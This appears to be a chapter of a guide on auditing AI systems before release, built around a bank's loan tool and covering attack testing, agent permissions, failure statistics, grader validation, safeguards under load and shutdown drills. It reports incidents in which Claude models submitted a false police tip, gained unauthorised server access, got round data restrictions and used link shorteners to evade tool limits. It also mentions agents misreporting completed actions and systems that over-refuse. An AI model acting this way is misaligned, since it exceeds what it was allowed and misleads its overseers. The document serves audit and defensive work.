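Checkmate, which runs an online fact-checking service, took part in the pilot. It worried that attackers might get its tool to label fraudulent messages as authentic, and that they might knock it offline.

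Fixed lists of known attacks are a reasonable start, but attackers will adapt. Testers therefore also use red-teaming, in which people or other models probe the system and change their approach based on how it responds. At Changi Airport, the testing firm PRISM Eval generated thousands of hostile attempts against the chatbot.

The auditor should record failed attacks as well as successful ones, along with the testers' skills and the time they spent. Finding no successful attack means little if a beginner tested the system for only an afternoon. A low failure rate is also less reassuring in attack testing than in other tests, because an attacker who finds one method that works can keep using it. A typical weakness is that the system resists a hostile user but obeys an instruction in a file the user uploads.

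### Harmful or invented output

Singapore AISI gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that fabricates a refund policy. To test for this, the auditor asks some questions that the organisation's documents answer and some that they don't. The chatbot should respond to the second kind by saying that the answer isn't available. The auditor should keep each output alongside the passage that supports it, or a note that no passage does.

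What counts as harmful output varies from place to place. Fourtitude, whose chatbot serves public bodies and utilities in Malaysia, was concerned about offending local religious, cultural and racial sensitivities, and its tester wrote hostile prompts specific to the country. A general list of offensive terms would probably have missed many of these problems.

A system can also be too cautious. At Changi Airport, the testers measured how many requests the chatbot wrongly refused. Without such a measure, a chatbot that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score.

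### Limits on an agent's permissions

An agent is an AI system that acts through other software, for example by sending emails or issuing refunds. The auditor checks whether the agent can do anything its job doesn't require. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a companion report on agents, whose first principle is "least privilege", the rule that a system should have only the access it needs.

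The auditor lists every permission the agent has, removes the unnecessary ones and attempts each forbidden action in an isolated copy of the system. Some of these attempts should bypass the model and use the agent's account directly, because the model may later attempt a payment it once refused, and an account without payment rights would still block it. The auditor keeps the list of permissions and a log of what blocked each attempt as evidence.

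Agents can also make mistakes within their permissions. An agent may refund the wrong customer, or report that it has issued a refund when it hasn't, so the auditor should compare its account with the state of the software it acted on. An agent's tools may also break down or return nonsense, and the tests should include these failures.

Results for agents can depend heavily on the details of the test. Singapore AISI and UK AISI each led part of a joint exercise on testing agents. The organisers focused on methods instead of scores because earlier exercises had shown that small changes in method could greatly affect the results.

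### Changes in supplied models

The auditor can prepare for a supplier's changes to the model by building a regression set, a fixed collection of cases with recorded results, which the organisation reruns whenever the model changes. Running the set at least twice during the audit is worthwhile because it shows how much the results vary when nothing has changed. The records should give the exact model version for every run, not a name such as "latest".

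Testers have to compare the old and new versions case by case. Suppose both versions answer 950 of 1,000 cases correctly. The new version may still fail on 40 cases that the old one got right, and those 40 could all come from one group of customers. Another typical failure occurs when the new version formats its answers slightly differently and the software that reads them misinterprets them, even if the answers are correct.

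### How many trials are enough

A system that passes 300 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 1%. If the tests are independent and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% when *p* = 1%. A system with a failure rate of 1% or more would therefore pass all 300 tests less than 5% of the time, which is what it means to rule out higher rates "at 95% confidence".

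If a test finds no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate. That limit is about 3% after 100 trials and about 0.1% after 3,000. One failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. These numbers are sensible for finding common problems, but 50 prompts without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 5%. At the bank's peak of 2,000 applications an hour, even a 1% failure rate would mean 20 faulty results an hour.

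Detecting rare failures takes far more trials than people expect. The pilot's report and IMDA's guidelines both state that it takes about 10,000 prompts to detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. This is wrong, since 10,000 independent prompts have only a 63% chance of including at least one such failure. Reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000 prompts.

A single success is also weak evidence that a system will succeed every time. If it succeeds on 97% of independent tries, the chance of five successes in a row is 0.97⁵, or about 86%. This matters for an agent that must complete five steps correctly, or a customer who asks for the same thing every day of the working week.

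*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published by Google researchers on November 24, tested how reliably 18 models answer questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five reached 100% when they got credit for succeeding within several tries, so they were able to solve the problems but did not do so every time.

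These figures don't predict how often a model will fail at everyday work. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the benchmark's questions are unusually hard for models. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results are less relevant to a text-only system. The deployer would have to run each of its own cases more than once to learn how consistent its system is.

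### When errors cluster

The calculations above assume independent trials, but errors often cluster. Two systems might both succeed on 97% of tries. The first has a 3% chance of failing on each try, whatever the case, while the second always fails on the same 3% of cases. If the auditor runs every case five times, the first system will get about 86% of cases right all five times, and the second will get 97% right. The second system is more consistent, but customers whose cases it can't handle will never get a correct answer.

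Clustering also reduces how much the auditor learns from a given number of trials. If the 300 successes came from 60 cases with five variants each, and the variants of a case always succeed or fail together, the auditor effectively has 60 trials, and the failure rate could be as high as about 5% instead of 1%. When the variants are less strongly correlated, the effective number of trials is roughly *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of trials, *m* is the number in each cluster and *r* is the correlation within clusters, from 0 to 1. With *m* = 5 and *r* = 0.5, the 300 trials count as about 100.

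An auditor who has seen no failures can't estimate the correlation from the results, so the cautious choice is to count only the 60 separate cases. Humanity's First Exam has a similar problem with its families of related questions. Rojas (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the researchers calculated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole families instead of single questions. An auditor can do the same with cases that share a template, a source document or a customer. If there is time for only a few more trials, new cases will usually reveal more about the failure rate than repeats of old ones.

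Comparisons between groups need large samples. If a tool approves 60 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, the women's rate is 83% of the men's, which is above the four-fifths threshold. But the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 65% to 107%, so the result is compatible with both a serious gap and no gap. With 2,000 people in each group and the same approval rates, the interval narrows to between 79% and 88%. The auditor should report the interval along with the ratio.

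### When a model may grade another model

People can't read hundreds of thousands of outputs, so automated evaluations often use a language model to score them, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). Testers used model graders in 13 or 14 of the pilot's 17 projects (the report's text and table differ by one), usually alongside human reviewers.

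An ordinary program is the better choice when it can check the answer, such as whether a date matches or a file has changed, because it gives the same result every time. A model grader is more useful when the answer needs interpretation, such as whether a summary is complete or a reply is polite. But IMDA warns that model graders may give inconsistent results from one run to the next or be biased towards longer answers. Leigh Bates of PwC adds in the pilot's report that a grader might also be biased towards a model from its own family, though PwC had not seen this in its own assessments.

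The usual way to check a grader is to have experts mark a sample of the same answers and compare the marks. Overall agreement can be very misleading when bad answers are rare. If 50 of 1,000 answers are bad, a grader that passes everything will agree with the experts 95% of the time and catch none of the bad answers. The auditor should therefore measure separately how many bad answers the grader catches and how many good ones it rejects. The auditor may need to add bad answers to the sample, since a good system will produce few.

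Human marks can also be unreliable. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a paper on chat-based exams, argues that any examiner, human or AI, needs validating. It cites a study by Messer et al. in which 28 graders of computing work showed almost no agreement despite sharing a marking guide, and some were inconsistent when they marked the same work again. At least two experts should therefore mark the sample independently. If they often disagree, the auditor should first clarify the marking rule, because a grader can't reliably match a standard that the experts don't share.

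A model may reasonably do most of the grading if it catches nearly all the bad answers in a sample like this, its version stays fixed, and people review the cases where a wrong mark could change the audit's conclusion. It should not be the only grader for a failure that would stop the release.

### A test plan for the loan example

The scope statement for the bank's tool defined three criteria. The first two concern the human check and should be tested in a trial with the six reviewers at peak demand, and the third concerns approval rates. The bank's head of risk and the lead auditor approve the other criteria below in writing before the first test.

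| Area | Test | Criterion | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real task | Run 10,000 past loans with known outcomes, none of them used to build the tool. Sort them by score into five equal groups. | In each group, predicted and actual default rates differ by no more than two percentage points. | Scores, outcomes and the rule for choosing loans |
| Groups | Run at least 2,000 past applications from each sex and age band. Change only the stated sex in another 500. | Every approval rate is at least four-fifths of the highest, and no decision changes with the stated sex. | Counts for each group and for sex and age combined, with confidence intervals |
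| Data | Trace 300 randomly chosen records to the bank's original files. | No error would change a decision, and every field has a known source and permission. | Data inventory and the 300 comparisons |
| Hostile input | Two specialists spend five days on false data, altered documents and attempts to reach other applicants' records. | No attempt improperly changes a decision or exposes another applicant's data. | Log of all attempts, with restricted access |
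| Invented output | If the tool writes reasons for refusals, compare 300 of them with the factors behind the score. | No letter gives a reason that did not affect the score. | Letters, scores and markers' notes |
| Permissions | Use the tool's account in a test copy to try to move the referral cut-off, sign off a referred case and pay out a loan. | The software blocks every attempt. | Permission list and system logs |
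| Supplied models | Run 500 fixed cases on the first and last days of the audit. | Nobody finds an unexplained change in a decision. | Model versions and both sets of results |

The number of cases in each test depends on what the bank needs to learn. If the auditor traces 300 records and finds no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, assuming errors are independent. A random sample of this size could easily miss errors that all came from one branch, so the auditor might take some records from every branch. Experts can mark 300 refusal letters themselves, so the bank would need a model grader only if it wanted to check many more.

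The test of the real task covers only people whom the bank's old process considered good risks, because the bank doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A larger sample of past borrowers won't fill this gap, and the bank will use the new tool on all applicants. The bank could learn more by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse, within a limit on losses, and waiting to see who repays. That would take months or years, so before release the auditor can only report that the tool's accuracy for such applicants is unknown.

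## Testing whether safeguards work under load

Most safeguards work when nothing else is going wrong, so auditors also test them under the load of real use, which includes heavy traffic, failing components and more cases than the staff can comfortably check. A filter that catches every bad message in a quiet test can miss many in heavy traffic because it responds too slowly and the software stops waiting for it.

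The auditor decides what to test from the written claim about each safeguard. The bank's rule on referred applications is one such claim, and the others below are typical of what a bank might write about a lending tool.

| Safeguard | Written claim | Test under load | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human check | A person checks every referred application before the decision takes effect. | The six staff work a full day at peak demand, with planted errors in the queue. | Decisions sent unchecked, waiting time and share of errors caught |
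| Output filter | A program checks every message to an applicant before the tool sends it. | The auditor runs peak traffic, then slows the filter down and disconnects it. | Messages sent without a completed check |
| Log | The tool records every decision with its inputs, version and reviewer. | The auditor sends numbered applications at peak while the log's storage fills up. | Decisions without a complete record |
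| Rollback or shutdown | Staff can stop the tool within 15 minutes and return to the old process. | The auditor orders a stop at peak, without warning. | Minutes until the last decision goes out, and applications lost or decided twice |

### The human check at peak demand

At peak, the loan tool receives 2,000 applications an hour and refers 5% of them, or 100, to reviewers. A reviewer who spends four minutes on each can finish 15 an hour, so six reviewers can finish 90. The queue grows by ten an hour and reaches 80 after eight hours. Even if no more applications arrived, the team would need about 53 minutes to clear it.

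If the software holds every referred decision until somebody signs it off, the bank follows its rule, but the last applicants of the day wait almost an hour. Sending decisions out after a time limit would keep the wait short, but the bank would break its rule. With a 30-minute limit, the first unchecked decisions would go out after about five hours, and about 30 would have gone out by the end of the day.

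The reviewers might also keep pace by spending 3.6 minutes on each application instead of four, and they might go faster still if the queue got longer. There would then be no backlog and a signature on every decision. The trial includes planted errors because an auditor who measured only those two things would find nothing wrong.

The figure of 90 an hour is optimistic because it assumes nobody takes a break or falls ill. With one person absent, the team can check 75 an hour and the queue reaches 200 after eight hours. A seventh reviewer would raise capacity to 105, which is barely enough because applications don't arrive evenly. If peak demand continued indefinitely, the average wait would be about ten minutes with seven reviewers and less than two minutes with eight, according to a standard queueing model with random arrivals and widely varying handling times.

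Assuming eight hours at peak may be too pessimistic. If the peak lasted only two hours, 20 applications would be waiting at the end, and the reviewers could catch up as demand fell. The auditor needs the bank's hourly forecast as well as the highest figure.

The bank needs a trial because the arithmetic doesn't show whether four minutes is realistic, what the software does with applications nobody has reached, or whether the reviewers' work gets worse as the queue grows.

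Suppose the bank's trial lasts eight hours and goes as the arithmetic predicts. The reviewers check 720 of the 800 referred applications. When the office closes, the software empties its queue by sending out the other 80 decisions unchecked, which nobody had mentioned it would do. The human check therefore fails the first criterion in the scope statement.

The auditor has also planted 100 errors, early enough in the day for a reviewer to reach all of them. The reviewers catch 91, which meets the second criterion. They catch 49 of 50 in the morning but only 42 of 50 in the afternoon. If their accuracy had not changed, a gap at least this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The auditor should report both halves of the day, because the total doesn't show the decline, which could continue on a longer shift.

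Even the morning's result may overstate how well the reviewers catch errors. One in eight applications contained a planted error, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. The auditor could plant fewer errors per day over more days, which would be more realistic but take longer to produce a useful number.

### Reviews in name only

A disputed case at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, shows that a signature may not prove that anyone reviewed a decision. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PXDX, which Cigna used to decide whether to pay certain claims. An algorithm checked whether each claim was for a test or procedure that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

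According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At the four minutes the bank allows for a loan application, the same number of cases would take 20,000 hours.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said nobody was denied care, because the reviews took place after treatment. Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers. Two members of Cigna health plans sued the company in California over the system, The Hospitalist reported.

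Nobody outside Cigna appears to have tested the doctors' reviews, so the evidence consists of company records and former staff's accounts. The average of 1.2 seconds per claim doesn't show what happened to any particular claim. But 1.2 seconds is too short to read a medical file, so if the figure is right, the doctors can't have read more than a small fraction of the files.

The case also suggests that the way managers set up a check, rather than careless reviewers, can make it meaningless. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had handled. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team developed the list, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors. An auditor should ask what targets reviewers have and who would pay for more reviewers.

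Complaints are a slow and incomplete way to find such a problem. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. If wrong denials were no more likely than others to be appealed, Cigna would hear about only one in 20 of them. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, did appeal over a $350 blood test, but an outside doctor did not rule it justified until seven months after the test.

The auditor can measure how long reviewers keep each case open, which documents they look at and how often they disagree with the tool, but each measure can mislead by itself. A reviewer can leave a case on the screen while doing something else, and frequent agreement may only mean that the tool is usually right. If the tool is wrong about 2% of referred applications, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 98% of the time. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch is better evidence, because the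 purpose of the review is to catch errors.

### Failing open and failing closed

The loan tool asks the output filter to check each message and waits for a reply. If no reply comes within a set time, the call times out, and the software must handle the message without the filter's result. Suppose 2% of calls time out at peak and the software sends those messages anyway. With 2,000 calls an hour, 40 messages an hour go out unfiltered, or 320 over eight hours at that rate.

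An accuracy test of the filter alone would not reveal this. If the filter catches 99% of the bad messages it checks, but 2% of messages skip the check, the bank stops only about 97% of bad messages (0.98 × 0.99). About 3% get through, three times the 1% the accuracy test suggests. The share could be higher, because long messages may be more likely both to time out and to contain something wrong.

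Averages can hide the problem too. If the tool makes 10,000 calls a day and all 40 time-outs occur in the busiest hour, a daily report will show a failure rate of 0.4%. The auditor should ask for figures by the hour, or preferably by the minute.

A control fails open if it lets everything through when it breaks, and fails closed if it stops everything. An electric door lock that releases in a power cut fails open, which helps people escape a fire but lets thieves in. The bank's review queue fails open if the software sends out unreviewed decisions after a time limit, and fails closed if it holds them.

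A control that fails open lets through whatever it would have stopped, while one that fails closed causes the bank delay, lost business and extra work. If a share *p* of messages is bad, each bad one does harm *H*, and each delay costs *D*, then failing open is cheaper only when *p* × *H* is less than *D*. If 1% of messages are bad and a delay costs $2, failing closed is cheaper once the average bad message does more than $200 of harm. The applicant suffers much of that harm, so the bank should count the applicant's losses as well as its own.

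For the bank, failing closed is probably right, since most people can wait an hour for a loan decision. Failing open could be better for a chatbot that tells hospital visitors where the emergency exits are. An attacker who can overload the filter can get messages past it if it fails open, or shut down the service if it fails closed.

Someone still has to check the messages that the filter holds. If the bank sent its 40 timed-out cases an hour to the six reviewers, they would receive 140 cases an hour but could clear only 90. After eight hours, the queue would hold 400 cases instead of 80, assuming that a message takes as long to check as an application. A safe setting for the filter would then make the human check worse, and testing the two separately would not reveal the problem.

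If time-outs were independent, calling the filter again after each one would reduce them from 40 an hour to fewer than one (2% of 2% of 2,000). But if the filter times out because it is overloaded, each repeated call adds to its work and may cause more time-outs. The auditor should therefore test repeated calls at peak traffic.

The simplest way to test how a filter fails is to break it on purpose and count the messages that go out. The auditor should break it in several ways, since the software may handle each failure differently. For example, a programmer may have made the tool stop when the filter is unreachable but forgotten the case where it returns an empty reply, which the software then treats as "no problem found".

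### Gaps in the log

A log can fail unnoticed because the tool keeps making decisions. Many systems save records in batches so that applicants don't have to wait for the storage to respond. If records arrive faster than the storage can accept them, the software may discard some. If the software crashes before saving a batch, the whole batch may be lost.

These losses tend to occur when the bank most needs the records. The auditor also relies on the log to measure the other safeguards, so it makes sense to test the log first. If it drops records at peak load, it could miss both the messages that skipped the filter and the evidence that they did.

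The auditor numbers each test application, keeps a separate count of what went in and what came out, and compares both with the log. Counting only the log's entries wouldn't reveal a missing record. An eight-hour test at peak load produces 16,000 decisions. If all of them have records, the true loss rate is probably below about 0.02%, by the rule of three described earlier. But log failures usually affect many records at once, so the real limit is higher.

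Records can also be too incomplete to be useful, so the auditor should pick some decisions at random and ask a member of staff to reconstruct each one from the log, including the model version, the data it used and what the reviewer saw. If the log contains only the applicant's current address and the tool used an older one, nobody will be able to explain the decision later.

The bank must also decide what happens when the log stops working. If the tool keeps running, the bank will have decisions it can't explain or correct, but if the tool stops, a full disk could shut down the lending service. One compromise is to let the tool run for a few minutes while saving records to a second location, then stop it. An auditor can test this by filling the disk.

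### Time to detection

Even a complete log doesn't help until someone reads it. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was having the model invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a police tip form.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of such behaviour: Claude models submitted sensitive forms, ran commands on other organisations' servers, got round restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. The police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits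 a false tip* (2026).

Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip, on September 28, and nine more to tell the police, on October 7, according to press reports collected in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). But Anthropic dates its report to October 8. The police called the "two-month delay" unacceptable.

Anthropic could quote the tip word for word, so it presumably had a record of it from the start, and its log would probably have passed a test for completeness. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny reported that they did not rule out submitting forms. A monitor that looked only for breaches of the written instructions might therefore have missed the tip.

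People may also leave relevant records out of a search. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. The scan left out a set of transcripts that contained the fourth case, from January. Staff came across that set in August while preparing material for an outside evaluator.

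Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Software selected 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. Reviewing them by hand, at a minute each, would have taken more than 150,000 hours, so some automation was unavoidable. But a favourable result from such a search is reliable only if the software selects the right transcripts and the reviewing model fairly assesses the behaviour of its own model family.

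Monitoring systems need testing for the same reason other controls do. Rein and Kaufman (2026) report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that a three-week outside test found several new vulnerabilities in how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents.

A small fault becomes a large one if the bank is slow to respond. Suppose the output filter lets 40 messages through unchecked during one peak hour each day. If the bank takes 72 days to notice, it will have sent 2,880 unchecked messages.

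To measure the time to detection, the auditor introduces faults at times the monitoring staff don't know in advance. The auditor might make the test copy send out a referred decision without a signature, or might switch the filter off for ten minutes. The auditor then records when someone who can act on each fault learns of it. An alert sitting in an unread inbox doesn't count as detection.

The auditor must include in the results the faults that nobody found. If staff notice eight of ten faults after an average of 12 minutes and never notice the other two, the 12-minute average covers only the eight they noticed. A better report also gives the number missed, the length of the trial and the longest delay.

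Making the alarms more sensitive also produces more false ones. If a monitor flags 1% of acceptable messages, it produces about 20 false alarms an hour at the bank's peak. At four minutes each, they would take 80 minutes of staff time every hour, which is more than one person can handle. Overworked staff may then start to dismiss alarms without reading them, which would give the monitor the same weakness as the human check.

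### Stopping the tool

Staff may be able to switch off a tool quickly and still take hours to stop the harm. Suppose they need two hours to notice a fault, 20 minutes to reach someone with the authority to stop the tool and ten minutes to stop it. The bank could accurately report a ten-minute shutdown, but at peak load the tool would have handled 5,000 applications in the two and a half hours since the fault began.

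In a drill, the auditor introduces a fault, starts a timer and leaves the staff to respond. The timer stops when the last affected decision has gone out, not when someone presses the shutdown button, because the button may stop new applications while the software keeps sending decisions already in its queue. The drill should take place while the usual manager is away, since a shutdown that only one person can authorise depends on reaching that person.

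Rollback means returning to an earlier version or to the old process. It can fail because the new version saved records in a format the earlier one can't read, or because the bank has moved the people who ran the old process to other jobs. The auditor should run the old process at peak traffic too. If it can no longer handle 2,000 applications an hour, the bank's alternative is to stop lending until it repairs the tool, and the release committee should know that in advance.

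After the stop, the auditor compares the list of applications with the list of decisions to find any applications the bank lost or decided twice. Rolling back the software doesn't undo refusals that applicants have already received, so the drill should continue until staff have used the log to produce a correct list of everyone affected.

Some organisations automate the stop. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. This avoids waiting for staff to notice and decide, but it works only for behaviour the classifier recognises, and a false alarm ends a legitimate task. The bank could use a simpler rule, such as stopping the tool if more than 1% of filter calls time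 out within five minutes. The auditor would then test that the rule stops the tool when it should and that an ordinary busy hour doesn't trigger it.

### Substitutes for a period of use

Before release, an auditor has no period of use from which to judge operating effectiveness. The auditor can use several substitutes, but each lacks some feature of real use.

Load testing is safest in a copy of the system, where mistakes can't harm applicants. The auditor can send twice the expected traffic or break components on purpose. But a copy often has smaller servers or cleaner data than the real system. To save money or stay within a supplier's limits, testers may also replace the supplier's model with a stand-in that always answers promptly, which leaves the part most likely to be slow untested. A successful load test on the copy also doesn't prove that the real system is set up the same way.

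Load tests also need to last long enough to reveal problems that build up slowly. After ten minutes at peak, the bank's reviewers would be fewer than two applications behind, and nobody would see a problem. Disks that fill up and programs that gradually use more memory may take days to fail.

In silent running, the tool processes real applications while the old process continues to make the decisions. This provides real data and variation in traffic, and allows the old and new decisions to be compared. It is a weak test of the human check, because reviewers who know their answers don't count may take less care. If they also have to do their normal work, they may be more rushed than they would be after release. Silent running also can't show how applicants would respond to the tool's decisions, for example by appealing or by learning which answers get a loan approved.

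A limited release uses the tool for real decisions about a small share of applicants. It is the only substitute with real consequences for the people on both sides. It can therefore also do harm, so the bank should complete the other tests first.

A limited release can easily fail to reproduce the load of a full one. At 5% of peak traffic, the bank's tool would receive 100 applications an hour and refer five. Six reviewers would share 20 minutes of work an hour, and the human check would look excellent. The bank could reproduce the pressure of full release by assigning one reviewer to one-sixth of the traffic. About 17 referrals an hour would then reach someone who can check 15. Because the applicants are real, the bank would have to hold any decisions left over. This test only approximates full release, because a queue for one person behaves less predictably than a queue shared by six.

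Failure drills test responses to rare events that might not occur in months of normal operation, such as a lost connection or two absent reviewers. They are the best evidence that shutdown and rollback work, since staff would otherwise use these procedures for the first time in an emergency. But people respond faster when they expect a drill, and a drill covers only failures that somebody thought of. Bot Mutiny reported that, in tests, Anthropic's new safeguards blocked all the cases it had described. That check is necessary, but it is weak evidence that the safeguards would block the next unexpected action, because the designers already knew what they had to block.

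For the loan tool, the bank could reasonably start with load tests and drills in the copy, then run the tool silently, then do a small release with a proportionate number of reviewers. If the bank is short of time, it should keep the full-day trial of the human check, since that check is already expected to fail based on the arithmetic.

None of these trials is likely to last long enough to include every unusual day. If a problem occurs at random about once every 30 days, a two-week trial has a 37% chance of including it. The bank would need about 90 days for a 95% chance. Some events follow the calendar instead, so a trial in March can't show how the reviewers would cope with the applications that arrive before Christmas.

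## Grading the evidence and calculating a score

By the end of testing, the bank's auditor has results from sources as different as a full day's trial with the six reviewers and a conversation with a manager. The release committee needs to know how well each part of the tool performed and how strong the evidence is, and a single number can make it easy to confuse the two.

### A scale for evidence

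An auditor can build a scale by starting with no evidence and asking what each further step adds. The table does this for the claim that, at peak demand, a person checks every referred application before the decision takes effect.

| Grade | Evidence | In the loan example | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The bank assumes that somebody checks. | Anything |
| 1 | A statement | The head of lending tells the auditor that staff check every case. | The speaker may be mistaken or have an interest in the answer. |
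| 2 | A document | The auditor reads the written rule and the staff rota. | Staff may not follow the rule, and the software may not enforce it. |
| 3 | One observed test | The auditor watches the reviewers work a full day at peak demand. | The day may have been unusual, or the staff unusually careful. |
| 4 | Repeated tests under realistic conditions | The auditor repeats the trial on several days, some with a reviewer absent. | Rare events and later changes could still cause a failure. |

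The order follows the accountants' ranking of audit methods, which puts inquiry at the bottom. Each grade applies to a particular claim. The bank's written rule is excellent evidence that a rule exists, but it gets only a 2 as evidence that staff follow it. The auditor should therefore write the exact claim beside each grade.

More evidence of the same kind doesn't raise the grade, so statements from five managers still get a 1. When two pieces of evidence conflict, the auditor should normally rely on the stronger one, so a trial in which decisions went out unchecked outweighs a rule that forbids this.

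To earn a 4, a claim needs tests on several occasions, because anything unusual about a single day could affect every result. The test conditions must also be realistic. Ten trials in a copy of the system would still earn only a 3 if the testers had replaced the supplier's model with a stand-in that always answers promptly.

### Depth and coverage

The scale doesn't show how thorough the auditor was. An auditor who skims one page of policy and one who analyses the whole design would both record a 2. In its guide for assessors, SP 800-53A, NIST therefore rates every examination, interview and test on depth and coverage. Depth is how rigorous and detailed the work is, and coverage is how many items the assessor looked at and of what types. Each can be basic, focused or comprehensive. The detailed descriptions below come from the 2014 revision, which NIST (2022) has since replaced, but both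 attributes remain in use.

For a test, the three depths correspond to black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Interviews progress from general questions to probing ones. For documents, NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview* uses the verbs "review", "study" and "analyze" for the three depths.

Basic coverage requires a representative sample. Focused coverage adds the specific items that matter most to the assessment, and comprehensive coverage also requires the sample to be large enough. At the bank, an auditor might take 50 referred applications at random for basic coverage, then add the largest loans and the cases that arrived just before closing time for focused coverage.

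NIST also limits what an assessor can conclude at each level. Basic work can show that a control is in place and free of obvious errors. Focused work gives more confidence that the control operates as intended, and comprehensive work gives more confidence that it does so "on an ongoing and consistent basis". A grade of 4 on the evidence scale implies that a control works consistently, so it is sensible to withhold that grade from any test with only basic depth or coverage, however often the auditor repeats the test.

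The guide supports only part of the scale, because NIST, unlike the accountants, does not rank examining, interviewing and testing against one another. An auditor can combine the two by recording the grade with the depth and coverage ratings. For example, the auditor might record the bank's full-day trial as "3, focused depth, comprehensive coverage" because the auditor knew how the queue software worked and included all six reviewers.

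### Strong evidence of a poor result

The auditor scores results on a separate scale from 0 to 4. A part of the tool scores 4 if it meets all its criteria without a finding, and 3 if it meets them but the auditor records a minor finding against some other requirement. It scores 2 if it misses a criterion but the consequences are limited, 1 if the failure could harm applicants, and 0 if it is missing or doesn't work at all.

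Suppose the auditor tests three areas and at first assesses the human check only from its documents. The trial described in the previous section then takes place.

| Area | Result | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 4 | 3 | In one run on 10,000 past loans, predicted and actual default rates stayed within two percentage points of each other. |
| Security | 3 | 3 | Two specialists found no successful attack in five days, but error messages revealed the software's version. |
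| Record-keeping | 4 | 4 | Every decision had a complete record in tests at peak traffic on three days. |
| Human check, on paper | 4 | 2 | The rule covers every referred application and requires the check before the decision takes effect. |
| Human check, after the load test | 1 | 3 | The software sent out 80 of 800 referred decisions unchecked. |

The human check scores 1 instead of 0 because the reviewers checked 720 applications and caught 91 of the 100 planted errors. Its result fell by three points while its evidence grade rose by one. If the auditor averaged the two numbers, the check would fall only from 3 to 2, and the better evidence would partly hide the worse result.

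Some schemes, including the AI Assurance Levels, grade the evidence separately from the score. According to the consultancy ITG, the US Department of Defense assesses its contractors' security at three levels, which reflect how thorough the assessment was and how confident the department is in the result. At the lowest level, the contractor assesses itself.

Other scales mix them. For the master's thesis *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems* at the University of Washington, Bhaladhare (2026) built an AI tool that scores an organisation on 30 controls, five in each of six areas: governance, data, risk and suppliers, technical security, transparency, and monitoring. A control scores 0 if it doesn't exist, 1 if there is only a verbal claim, 3 if staff consistently follow a formal procedure, and 5 if it is automated and continuously improving.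 On such a scale, a good filter with no paperwork could score 1.

Bhaladhare tried the tool on three invented organisations and wrote the evidence files for each. In the first trial, the tool couldn't read three word-processor files and scored the controls they described at 2 or below. After a manual review, Bhaladhare corrected the scores to 3, 3 and 4. Seven other controls scored too low because the person running the session left out evidence or supplied the wrong file. Bhaladhare argues that the tool was right to score only what it received, which is a fair rule for an audit. But a reader who saw only the total couldn't tell a lost file from a missing safeguard. With separate scales for evidence and results, the auditor would record an evidence grade of 0 when a file was missing and leave the result blank.

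### What an average hides

The four results add up to 15 points out of 16 (94%) before the load test and 12 (75%) after it. If the pass mark were 70%, the bank could still release the tool, even though it sent out a tenth of its referred decisions unchecked in the load test.

The bank could also change the total without changing the tool. The score after the load test would be 85% if the human check counted for 10% of the total and the other areas for 30% each, but 65% if the human check counted for 40% and the others for 20% each. The choice of weights would decide whether the tool passed. Adding four easy areas that each scored 4 would raise the equally weighted average from 75% to 88%, even though the queue would still empty itself at closing time.

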